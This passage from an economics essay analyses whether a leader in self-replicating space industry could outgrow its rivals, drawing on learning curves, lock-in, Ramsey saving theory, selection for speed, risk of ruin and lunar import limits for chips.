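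It is also hard to tell whether production causes costs to fall. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) points out that if output grows exponentially, a cost that falls with experience looks the same as one that falls steadily with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that, on historical data, Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than a simple time trend. If costs fall with time regardless of who is producing, the leader and the latecomer benefit equally and the ratio between them doesn't change.

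Even when learning is real, rivals get some of the benefit. Irwin and Klenow found that a chip firm learned three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one, and that firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Little of this experience carried over to the next generation of chips, so a latecomer could enter with a new generation at only a small disadvantage.

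How much learning leaks to rivals depends partly on the leader's choices. Goldberg and colleagues also found strong learning across borders, which they attribute to licensing, joint research and shared customers, all of which a firm can refuse. Governments can also influence who gains experience. SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research brief from Stanford, describes how China subsidized only electric cars with domestic batteries. Chinese battery makers grew quickly, and their costs fell faster than those of rivals such as Panasonic and Samsung.

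Rockets may be the most relevant case, since whoever can launch cheaply can send a larger seed. Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) finds that SpaceX's price per kilogram fell by about 20% for each doubling of the total mass it had launched. Rivals can benefit from these lower prices by buying launches from SpaceX, although up to 75% of the price may be its margin. SpaceX could keep the whole advantage by refusing to carry a rival's seed.

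### Research, large plants and shared networks

Research also favours larger industries, because a better design costs the same to develop whether its owner builds ten factories or ten thousand. A larger industry can therefore afford more research for each machine it operates. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) describes a feedback loop in which new ideas raise output, higher output pays for more AI systems, and these systems produce more ideas.

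In Davidson's account, a similar loop ran for most of human history, with people in place of AI systems. World economic growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from the late nineteenth century, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people and more ideas. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year.

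This history is some evidence that increasing returns can last for thousands of years, but it describes the world as a whole. If rivals can all use each other's ideas, growth depends on their combined size, so they all speed up together and their shares don't change. Research gives the leader a growing share only if the leader can keep its best designs to itself, or if latecomers take a long time to copy them.

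The gains from large plants are harder to copy but end sooner. Goldberg and colleagues put the cost of building a chip factory at about $2 billion, which a small industry could not justify. But once an industry can use one such factory at full capacity, a second has about the same costs as the first, and returns become roughly constant.

For example, suppose every lunar industry needs 50 tonnes of control and repair equipment that doesn't help to build new machines, however large the industry grows. If the leader has 200 tonnes in total and the latecomer 100, the leader has three times as much productive machinery (150 tonnes against 50). Its share of the total mass rises from 67% and levels off at 75% as the fixed equipment becomes negligible.

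Transport and power networks can favour the leader for longer. A 10,000-tonne mass driver would be a heavy burden for a factory that launched 1,000 tonnes a year, but a minor one for a factory that launched a million. Railways have similar economics. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) cites strong evidence that the cost of moving freight by rail in the United States fell as traffic on the same track increased.

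The owner of a network keeps this gain if it can turn rivals away or charge them high tolls. If the owner lets everyone use the network at cost, latecomers benefit at least as much, because they avoid building their own. A leader might prefer to share anyway, since more traffic would lower its costs.

### How an early lead can lock in a technology

Brian Arthur's paper shows how chance could decide which network or standard wins. In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. Nobody owns either technology, and besides their own preference, people consider only how many others have already chosen each one.

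The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in *Path Dependence*. People who prefer technology A start with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and people who prefer B start with the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everybody chooses A from then on.

Before that point, the lead moves up or down at random, like a count of heads minus tails. It takes about 400 choices on average for one side to get 20 ahead, and each technology has an even chance of doing so. But if A starts with a lead of ten, its chance of winning rises to 75%. Arthur proves that if returns keep increasing, one technology eventually takes the whole market with probability 1. If learning runs out and the payoffs level off, the two technologies may share the market.

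The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is better at first, but B improves three times as fast and would overtake A after 30 adoptions. Everyone still chooses A, because nobody has a reason to be one of the first 30 to choose B.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the model, argue that people who can foresee this outcome have an incentive to prevent it. B's supplier could sell at a loss until the technology improved and recover the money later. They also dispute the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists thought had shut out the much faster Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at only 2% to 6%. Puffert replies that suppliers of a new technology often can't tell how good it will become, so they don't know which losses are worth accepting.

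This criticism is mostly about whether a bad technology can win, and a head start could still decide between two equally good ones. A bigger problem for applying Arthur's model to space is that it assumes many independent buyers, while a company that builds all its own factories chooses its own standards, whatever others have chosen. Lock-in would matter more if hundreds of smaller firms had to decide whose power connectors, fuel or launch services to use.

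Lock-in may also be only regional. More than half of the world's railways use the track width that George Stephenson took from a coal tramway near Newcastle, but Australia and Argentina each still have three widths because each country's rail networks grew up separately before there was much traffic between them. Industries on the Moon and in the asteroid belt might keep different standards for the same reason.

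### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's 2025 "Superexponential Growth Argument", Davidson applies increasing returns to whole countries, assuming that AI and robots can do all the work. A country can then invest its output in making more labour, which produces more output, and growth accelerates. If every country grows according to the equation with p = 2 and the same k, the one that starts largest eventually produces more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

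Countries that trade freely with one another would behave like a single economy, so the largest country would not necessarily outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow the US economy. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest.

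Davidson thinks a leader in AI might pass this threshold. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, rising from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

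The threshold falls if the leader's rivals stay divided. In the example with economies of 60 and 40, the leader had 86% of the total after a year and a half. If the 40 were split into four separate economies of 10, they would add up to only 47 by then, and the leader would have 93%. Better technology also lowers the threshold. With p = 2 and a k 20% higher than its rivals', a leader could outgrow a united rest of the world from a starting share of about 46%.

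For space industry, the half has to include factories on Earth while they are much larger than those in space, because rivals could use them to build and launch seeds.

A trading bloc that passed the threshold might still hesitate to use its advantage. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could exclude the remaining 25 in the same way, and the process could repeat. People who expected this might prefer a rule against excluding anyone.

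Davidson gives four reasons why this might not stop them. Some people would take the risk, as coup leaders do. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, might hold the group together because no subgroup would have a similar reason to exclude the rest. Members might use AI to make binding promises not to split. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a breakaway.

Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing of these. Government power would be less reassuring if much of the country's industry were spread across the asteroid belt, where self-replicating factories would be hard to police from Earth.

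The whole argument also assumes that the leader can manage without the trade it gives up and can stop others from copying its technology. Davidson considers copying the strongest objection and is unsure whether the argument holds despite it.

### What would slow the acceleration

New ideas tend to become harder to find. Davidson's 2021 report notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, while growth in output per person has stayed constant. The growing difficulty brings p closer to 1 but not necessarily below it. If each doubling of an industry's efficiency takes ten times as much research as the last, and research grows in proportion to the industry, p is 1.3. If each doubling takes a thousand times as much, p is 1.1.

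Efficiency also has physical limits. Google's analysis of launch costs estimates that fuel for SpaceX's Starship rocket costs about $8 per kilogram of cargo, so experience could not make launches cheaper than that unless fuel became cheaper. An industry near several such limits would go back to growing at a steady rate.

One disadvantage of size is that large systems are difficult to change. British railways used small, inefficient coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites an estimate that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But many owners controlled the wagons, and the savings would have been small until most were replaced.

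A single owner would avoid some of this trouble, but a leader with a million old factories would still have more to convert than a latecomer starting with the newest design. Distance would also slow coordination. A radio signal takes about 45 minutes to travel between opposite sides of the asteroid belt, so factories there would have to make many decisions without waiting for signals from each other.

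### How long growth would have to accelerate

The equation gives the amount of growth needed to turn any lead into a larger one. If the leader starts r times as large as its rival and then grows by a factor of G, the new ratio R satisfies

R^(p−1) − 1 = G^(p−1) × (r^(p−1) − 1)

To go from a 60% share to 90%, the leader has to raise the ratio of its industry to its rivals' combined industry from 1.5 to 9. The table shows how long this takes if the leader starts at a rate of one doubling a year and none of its gains spread to rivals.

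| Exponent p | Corresponding learning rate | Doublings by the leader | Years | Leader's doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.4% | 50 | 24 | 9 weeks |
| 1.14 | 9.2% | 19 | 9 | 8 weeks |
| 1.32 | 20% | 9 | 4 | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 1.4 | 3 weeks |

With an exponent of 1.05, a leader with a 100-tonne seed would go through most of the 54 doublings the asteroid belt allows before it reached a 90% share. With an exponent of 1.32, it would need nine doublings, and nearly all of the belt would still be untouched. The leader takes considerably longer to reach that share if knowledge leaks between rivals. If each learns a third as much from the other's output as from its own, as Irwin and Klenow found for chip firms, the nine doublings become about 18.

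The leader can reach a 90% share even if growth stops accelerating earlier. Suppose both industries start with identical seeds and follow the same growth curve until they reach the shortest doubling time that technology allows. The leader reaches it first, and its share keeps rising until the latecomer does too. From then on both grow at the same steady rate, and the leader stays 2^(D/T) times as large as the latecomer. This is the same ratio as in ordinary exponential growth, except that T is now the shortest doubling time.

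A one-year head start therefore gives the leader a 90% share if the doubling time eventually falls to about 3.8 months. Reaching that doubling time takes about five doublings at a 20% learning rate and about 12 at 9.2%. Binder's limit on the doubling time for solar power systems is much shorter than 3.8 months, although other machines may be harder to speed up.

This holds only if the latecomer goes through the same slow early years as the leader. If it could start with the leader's latest methods, both would grow equally fast from that day on. At a 20% learning rate, the leader would be about 2.2 times as large as the latecomer when the latecomer started, and its share would stay at 69%.

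## Reinvestment, consumption and selection for fast growth

The comparisons so far assume that both rivals reinvest everything they make. But owners also want to consume some of what their machines produce, and whatever they consume cannot be used to build more machines. A latecomer might therefore catch up by consuming less.

### Saving and growth

To a good approximation,

actual growth rate = saving rate × maximum growth rate

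The saving rate is the fraction of output that the owner reinvests, not counting replacement of worn-out machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries that start at the same size and could both grow at 0.80 per year. One saves everything and the other saves half, so they grow at 0.80 and 0.40. After two years the first is 4.95 times its original size (e^1.6) and the second is 2.23 times (e^0.8), so the first is about twice as large as the second. After ten years it is 55 times as large.

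Here, consumption means any use of output that doesn't enlarge the industry. A lunar factory that sends half its output into orbit as AI satellites is consuming half, unless its owner spends the revenue on more equipment for the Moon.

People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Binder expects automation to remove that obstacle. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, and its people's consumption would double at the same rate.

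At these rates, a country can soon make up for delayed consumption. Suppose the country that saves half its output saved everything for two years and then went back to saving half. At the end of the two years, its economy would be 2.2 times as large as if it had never changed. About 11 months later, its people would have made up for all the consumption they had missed.

How much consumption reduces the industry's eventual size also depends on whether consumption grows with the industry. If the owner of a 100-tonne seed that could double every year removes 20 tonnes a year forever, the industry ends up about 29% smaller than it would have been, a loss of half a doubling however long the growth lasts. If the owner instead removes 20% of the output, the industry loses one doubling in every five.

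### How much a planner would save

Economists usually work out the best saving rate with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928. For an industry with constant returns, the Ramsey rule is

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the maximum growth rate and ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less the planner values a benefit for each year of delay. The last term, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling everyone's consumption halves the value of one more unit if η is 1, and cuts that value to a quarter if η is 2.

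Reinvested output grows at rate r, but each unit consumed later is worth less because of impatience (ρ) and because people will be richer by then (η × g). Under the best plan, reinvested output grows at the same rate as the value of each unit falls, which gives the rule r = ρ + ηg.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, with construction delays included, the rule lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, which raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.2 years. The planner saves a little over half of output. These figures fit a discount rate of about 10% a year and an η of about 1.5.

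Reasonable planners could choose very different saving rates. When ρ is small compared with r, the saving rate is roughly 1/η. Most estimates of η that Binder cites lie between 1 and 2, so the planner might save anywhere from half to nearly everything. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common estimate of η was 1 and the average was 1.35.

Danger also reduces saving, because planners have less reason to build factories that may not survive. A planner who saw a 30% chance each year of losing everything would use a ρ of at least 0.30. With the other figures unchanged, growth would fall to 0.19 per year, a doubling time of 3.6 years. This effect could slow a small rival more than a leader if the rival expected the leader to seize its factories.

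The Ramsey rule describes a planner with no competitors. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, which would raise saving above the level the rule gives.

### How the most patient household ends up with everything

Ramsey ended his paper by conjecturing that society would eventually divide into thrifty people living in bliss and improvident people living at subsistence. Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In his model, households earn wages, cannot borrow and differ in patience, and each extra unit of capital earns less than the one before.

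Suppose one household has a discount rate of 3% and another has a rate of 5%. While capital earns 4%, the patient household saves and the impatient one spends its savings. As capital accumulates, the return falls to 3%, and the patient household stops adding to its wealth. By then the impatient household has run out of capital and lives on its wages.

Becker proved that this is the only state in which the economy can remain unchanged, but not that the economy must reach it. Later economists found exceptions in versions where time moves in separate steps, including one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proves that when time is continuous, as in Ramsey's original model, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite period. But *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*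 (Bouché and Pakhnin) finds that less patient people may keep some capital if newcomers with no wealth continually join the economy.

Returns in a self-replicating industry don't fall until resources become scarce. Hayashi notes that when the return stays constant, households split into those whose wealth shrinks toward nothing and those whose wealth grows without limit. At a return of 59% a year, almost anyone would be patient enough for their wealth to grow. Less patient parties would still lose share, but they would keep getting richer.

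Becker's result becomes more relevant after saturation, when returns fall and impatient owners might sell their asteroids to patient ones. A leader would then keep its share permanently only if it were at least as patient as everyone else. Owners who sold might also be worse off than in Becker's model, since they could not live on wages if machines did all the work.

### Which investors survive

When the future is uncertain, accurate beliefs matter as well as patience. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that only these two traits determine whether an investor keeps any wealth in the long run, provided that people can trade on every possible outcome and the total amount available to consume stays within fixed limits.

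Patience and accurate beliefs can compensate for each other. Suppose investors repeatedly bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. By Blume and Easley's measure, believing the coin is fair hurts an investor as much as discounting the future by an extra two percentage points per toss. A patient investor with slightly wrong beliefs can therefore drive out an accurate but impatient one.

Blume and Easley explain in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that in an economy that grows without limit, survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which η measures in the Ramsey rule.

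Mistaken beliefs can even help if people cannot trade against every outcome. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, optimists overestimate what an asset will pay and bid up its price. Investors with correct beliefs respond by consuming more and saving less, which is the best choice for them, and they eventually lose all their wealth. Similarly, an owner who was too optimistic about lunar factories might reinvest more and outgrow a realistic rival, provided the optimism didn't also lead to bad designs.

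### Colonists selected for speed

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies selection to space settlement. In its model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up industry there and launch seeds toward other oases. Hanson assumes that the first colonists to reach an oasis get it, that colonists have varied goals, and that settlement has continued for many generations.

The number of successful new colonies per oasis is

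G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources available for launching seeds, C is the cost of each seed and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. If G were more than 1 at the frontier, some colonists could accept fewer descendants in exchange for speed, by leaving earlier or flying faster. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G equals 1, when there is nothing left to trade for speed. An oasis might then launch a million seeds so fast that only one of them arrived.

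Colonists at the frontier thus use all their resources to stay there, whatever the first colonists wanted. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up, leaving few people and many unused resources in their wake.

These assumptions fit the solar system poorly. Selection needs many competitors with different habits and enough generations for the fastest to take over, but two or three countries might divide the asteroid belt in a few dozen doublings. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) makes a similar point about settling other galaxies. Hanson's colonists make many short trips, but a civilisation that sent probes directly to distant galaxies would go through few generations, leaving less time for selection. In Sandberg's model of a race between two groups, the group with more resources wins by sending the same probes faster.

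Hanson also finds that colonists selected for speed would generally wait to launch until growth at home slowed. If that applies to the solar system, rivals would mostly fill it before leaving for the stars.

### Growing first and consuming later

Carl Shulman argues that selection for speed need not select for values. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another that only wants to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second if it waits to create happy lives until there is nowhere left to expand.

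The only unavoidable handicap is carrying instructions for what to do later. Shulman suggests that these might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, leaving it about a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of 10 billion light years. In an infinite universe even that lag would eventually decide which probes win, but the expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can travel. The solar system is far smaller, so a tiny handicap would matter even less there.

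Hanson accepted that patient colonists could do this if they held much of the frontier from the start, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is different from finding a patient human. Computers can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which would make drift from the original goals less likely.

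I see no reason to doubt this argument for goals that can wait, but some goals can't. Retired voters who want better healthcare gain little from an industry whose benefits arrive in 54 years, which is how long it would take to fill the asteroid belt at one doubling a year. If the industry doubled every month, the wait would be four and a half years, which they might accept. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage in very rapid industrial growth. One reason might be that they can hold down consumption without having to win elections.

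A party could also postpone consumption repeatedly. Once it had filled its part of the solar system, it would have less reason to keep saving, unless it then joined a race for other stars.

### Agreements, taxes and a dominant power

Rivals might instead agree to slow down. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage large enough that a slow-growing party could safely ignore its rivals. If none of these conditions holds, people may end up with a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi gives the spread of farming as an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which gradually took over the land.

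A tax on everyone's output would slow growth without changing the ratio between equally fast rivals, but a tax on the leader alone could change it. If the leader paid a fifth of its output and the latecomer paid nothing, the latecomer would double in size five times for every four times the leader did. It would be hard to find a government strong enough to collect the tax from a leader that owned most of the industry.

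Binder doubts that a ban on automated industry would hold, because any country that allowed such industry would become vastly richer than the others within a few years. Agreements to save less would also need frequent inspections. If two countries agreed to save half but one secretly saved everything, the cheat's industry would be about 50% larger than its rival's after a year, at a maximum growth rate of 0.80. If full saving doubled an industry every month, the cheat's would be 64 times as large as its rival's after a year.

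Enforcement gets harder once someone has left. In a mailing-list message from March 1998, Hanson pointed out that when colonists travel at the fastest sustainable speed, the resources needed to catch anyone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with the distance. This is a stronger reason to reach an agreement before settlement begins than to give up on one. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

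### The risk of ruin

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that markets favour investors with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, rather than the highest expected profit. For an even-odds bet on a coin that wins 60% of the time, staking 20% of one's wealth on each toss gives the best long-run growth. Staking everything each time gives a higher expected profit, but only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten tosses. For a similar reason, a firm that pays out too much of its earnings to shareholders will eventually meet a run of losses it cannot cover.

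A space industry could face the same choice. Suppose a cautious design doubles every 12 months, while a risky one doubles every 11 months but has a 5% chance each year of total failure, perhaps because a software fault spreads to every machine. After 54 years, the risky industry would be 30 times as large as the cautious one if it survived. Its expected size would be nearly twice that of the cautious industry, but there would be a 94% chance that it had already failed.

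The number of competitors changes which strategy wins. In a race between one cautious party and one reckless party, the cautious one would probably win. Among 100 cautious parties and 100 reckless ones with independent risks, about six reckless parties would survive, and together they would own nearly two-thirds of the industry. In a much longer race, these survivors would fail too, but the asteroid belt would be full before then.

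A party that is behind has more reason to gamble, since it would lose by playing safe. To reach anything first in Sandberg's race, the weaker group may have to launch probes with a high chance of failure, while the stronger group can use safer ones.

### The cost of defence and control

Defence and internal control slow growth the same way consumption does. If they take 10% of output, growth falls to 90% of its maximum.

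Defence is likely to burden the follower more than the leader if safety requires matching the leader's forces. Suppose a leader four times as large as its rival spends 5% of its output on weapons. The rival has to spend 20% of its own output to match it, so it grows more slowly and the gap widens. Matching the leader then takes an even larger share. After six or seven more doublings by the leader, the follower would have to spend everything on defence and could not grow at all. The follower would do much better if defence took fewer resources than attack. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled system because its owner could destroy the resources first.

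Internal control probably takes a larger share of the leader's output, since the leader has more machines to supervise over a larger region. But the effect would have to be strong to close a gap quickly. Suppose both industries would double every year without this burden, but control takes an extra 1% of output for every doubling since the seed. A leader that began two doublings ahead would still be 1.2 doublings ahead after 54 years. A rebellion or fault that disabled half of the leader's factories would set it back one doubling in a day.

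### How much saving matters over a few dozen doublings

How much saving matters depends on why rivals save different amounts. The table shows how much larger than its rival the faster party becomes over the 54 doublings between a 100-tonne seed and the mass of the asteroid belt. In the third column, the rival always saves 90% as much. In the fourth, the rival follows the Ramsey rule with the same η of 1 but a discount rate two percentage points higher.

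| Faster party's doubling time | Time for 54 doublings | Size ratio if the rival saves 90% as much | Size ratio if the rival is less patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.5 years | 42 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 54 years | 42 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 270 years | 42 | 220 |

A fixed difference in saving rates sets the rival back by the same fraction of each doubling, however fast industries grow. A small difference in discount rates matters less when industries double quickly, because the race ends before the difference can add up. The proofs that the most patient party eventually owns everything are therefore weak evidence about a race that lasts a few years or decades. Differences in η matter more, because they affect the saving rate even when growth is very fast.

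A head start also lets the leader consume some of its output without falling behind. A leader that began two doublings ahead could consume about 3.7% of its output throughout 54 doublings and finish level with a rival that consumed nothing. If the leader had grown enough to collect 1% of the Sun's output, 3.7% of that energy would be about 7 billion times what humanity uses today.

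## Self-contained replicators and industries that depend on trade

A factory that is short of a part it cannot make can't expand, even if its owner reinvests everything. Its growth then depends on its suppliers and how many of those parts they deliver. An industry with full closure makes all its own parts, so it could grow without trading with anyone.

### Matter, energy and information

Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can turn local material into every part it contains, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can run and repair itself without instructions from outside.

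To supply itself, the factory must make every part it needs, and make each one fast enough to meet its needs. If it needs 50 ball bearings a week but can make only one, the other 49 must come from Earth.

Information is the easiest thing to import, since radio can carry it. Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that a full description of the 100-tonne NASA seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. People on Earth could also operate lunar robots remotely, because a signal takes about two and a half seconds to get to the Moon and back. The asteroid belt is too far for this, so Metzger and colleagues expect robots there would have to work on their own.

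Making all of its own material parts is harder for a factory. A designer can list the parts it cannot make and add machines to make them, but those machines may contain other parts it also cannot make. The list ends at 200 kinds of part if the first 100 lead to 50 more, those lead to 25, and so on, but it never ends if every 100 lead to another 100. Industry on Earth shows that the list does end, since the world's machines together, with human help, make all of their own parts. But Freitas and Gilbreath note that nobody knows how small a complete set of machines could be.

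### Why the last few percent are hardest

The lunar soil in the NASA study is about 13% iron but only 0.01% carbon, and the study assumes that a factory can recover 93% of each. To make a one-kilogram part that is half iron, the factory would need to process about 4 kilograms of soil for the iron. If the part were also 1% carbon, the factory would need to process about 103 kilograms for the carbon. Importing 10 grams of carbon would therefore save most of the digging, provided the part contained nothing else as scarce.

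Freitas and Gilbreath found the same pattern for three lists of elements that a factory might need. For each list, lunar soil could supply more than 90% of the factory's mass if the factory processed 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Most of the 45 kilograms that the NASA design needs would therefore go toward the last tenth of its mass. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest as "vitamin parts", light parts that are hard to make.

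The calculation is probably too pessimistic for a factory near the lunar poles, where ice contains carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen. However, it covers only the supply of raw elements, not the difficulty of making things from them. Silicon makes up a fifth of lunar soil, but computer chips are still among the last things a lunar factory could make.

### What it takes to make a chip

A chip starts as silicon refined until it has fewer than about one foreign atom per billion. One plant grows the silicon into a large crystal and slices it into wafers. Another repeatedly prints patterns on the wafers with light, etches them, and adds thin layers of other materials. An advanced chip can take more than a thousand steps and about three months. The steps use special gases, acids and light-sensitive coatings, which come from chemical plants with their own supply chains.

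Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine weighs about 150 tonnes, 1.5 times as much as the entire NASA seed, and contains parts from a large network of suppliers. A factory that needed only a few chips could not use a much smaller machine, because printing one fine pattern requires the same precise mirrors and vibration control as printing a million.

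Chip plants also tend to be enormous because their owners want to spread these costs over a large output. Terafab, a chip plant that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build, would be 100 million square feet, according to Grush and Arroyo (2026) in *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*. That is more than 800 times the area of the unfolded NASA seed.

A lunar industry could use worse chips. Metzger and colleagues expect the first chips made on the Moon to have fewer transistors than chips from Earth, and the machines that print them would run on imported chips. Ellery's replicator would use no chips. By 2017 Ellery had shown that a circuit with two artificial neurons could steer a small rover around obstacles, a much simpler task than controlling a factory. The replicator also replaces rare-earth magnets with electromagnets, and copper wire with nickel or nickel alloys. These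 substitutions raise closure but lower performance, and some of the metals would have to come from asteroid fragments buried under the lunar surface.

### The import limit

Importing a few percent is easy while an industry is small. But suppose that 4% of the mass of all new machinery has to come from Earth, and that no more than 10,000 tonnes can arrive each year. Every tonne of imports goes into 25 tonnes of machinery, so the most the industry can add is

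10,000 / 0.04 = 250,000 tonnes a year

however much ore, sunlight and factory capacity it has. This is already a generous supply. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its share prospectus, says that the company had launched about 7,400 tonnes to orbit in its entire history up to the end of March 2026.

If m is the imported fraction, I is the maximum annual import and g is the growth rate, exponential growth ends when the industry reaches a mass of

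I / (m × g)

A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year reaches this point after about 12 years, at roughly 360,000 tonnes. From then on, it adds the same mass each year. After 20 years it reaches 2.4 million tonnes, compared with 105 million if it had kept doubling.

| Imported fraction of new mass | Most the industry can add per year | Mass when doubling ends | Years after a 100-tonne start |
|---|---|---|---|
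| 20% | 50,000 t | 72,000 t | 9.5 |
| 10% | 100,000 t | 144,000 t | 10.5 |
| 4% | 250,000 t | 361,000 t | 11.8 |
| 1% | 1 million t | 1.4 million t | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 10 million t | 14 million t | 17.1 |

Cutting imports from 20% to 0.1% would take a great deal of engineering and allow less than eight more years of doubling, and imports would still limit growth unless they were eliminated entirely.

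Wear tightens the limit. If 5% of machines wear out each year and their replacements need new imported parts, growth stops at 5 million tonnes, when replacements use up the whole supply. Salvaging chips from old machines would raise that limit.

The supplier can raise the limit by exporting more, but the lunar industry still can't grow faster than those exports for long. If exports double every three years, the industry will eventually do the same, even if its factories could double every year. The supplier can also slow the industry deliberately. Once the limit applies, halving deliveries halves the amount of new machinery, even though the imported parts are only a small fraction of its mass.

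Metzger and colleagues' model shows the same problem in terms of launch mass. If electronics stayed at 5% of the total mass and all came from Earth, the final 40,000-tonne industry would need about 2,000 tonnes of them, nearly 50 times the total mass the plan lands.

### Chips for SpaceX's lunar satellites

The satellite factories that SpaceX plans to build on the Moon would depend on chips from Earth. *Commercial Space Is Humming Along. Let’s Get Ready For Hyperdrive* (Meyerson, 2026) reports that the factories would use local material for most of a satellite's structure. Meyerson co-founded Interlune, which wants to mine the Moon, and is enthusiastic about the plan.

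This division suits an AI satellite, which Musk described as essentially "a lot of solar cells, a radiator, and laser links" (reported by Grush and Arroyo). Solar cells and radiators are bulky and fairly simple, so making them on the Moon would save a lot of launch mass. SpaceX estimates that adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year with satellites launched from Earth would mean lifting about a million tonnes annually, at a little over 100 kilowatts per tonne.

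If imports were 4% of a satellite's mass, 10,000 tonnes of them would be enough for about 25 gigawatts a year. A terawatt a year would take 400,000 tonnes, or 4,000 loads of SpaceX's Starship rocket at its design capacity of 100 tonnes, plus many more flights to refuel the ships on their way to the Moon. Musk's figure of 1,000 terawatts a year would take 400 million tonnes. At that scale SpaceX would almost certainly have to make chips in space, unless chips were a much smaller share of the satellite's mass.

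Most of these chips would go into satellites. The factories would need chips only for their own robots and controls, so a shortage would stop satellite production before it stopped the factories from expanding.

SpaceX wants to supply more of its own chips through Terafab, which Intel has also joined. The long-term goal is a terawatt of computing hardware a year. If it succeeds, one group of companies could control both the lunar factories and the supply of chips, their most important import. But when SpaceX filed its prospectus in June 2026, it had only a general framework with Tesla, with no agreement on specific projects, dates or spending. SpaceX's warning to investors about unproven technology is weak evidence of trouble. US law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure helps protect them from lawsuits, as Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be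 commercially viable* (2026) explains.

### One closed system or many specialised firms

A space industry could grow as a closed replicator, in which every site has all the necessary plants and copies all of them. Or it could consist of specialised firms that trade with one another. One firm might refine metal, another make chips and a third assemble robots, and none could build a complete factory alone.

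Metzger and colleagues prefer specialisation and avoid calling their lunar industry a "self-replicator". They point out that businesses on Earth don't copy themselves and that even living things, which do, depend on many other species. In their plan, one laboratory could make chips for every site on the Moon. It could be much larger than a single site would need, which would make each chip cheaper.

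Specialisation also allows a smaller start. Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest complete set of plants, including one for chips, weighs 10,000 tonnes. A seed that imported nothing would have to weigh at least that much. A 100-tonne seed that imported 4% of its new mass and doubled every year could reach 10,000 tonnes in nearly seven years, with only about 500 tonnes landed in total, including the seed. It could then build the missing plants. Needing to land less mass helps to explain why so many designs begin with imports.

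Long distances make trade harder. An industry can avoid waiting for parts by ordering ahead, but if it is growing quickly, it has to order enough for the much larger industry it will be when they arrive. If it doubles every year and delivery takes two years, the parts in transit must be enough for three times the machinery that already exists. If 4% of the machinery's mass is imported, a 100,000-tonne industry would have 12,000 tonnes of parts on the way. The supplier would have to make those parts well before the machines that need them are built.

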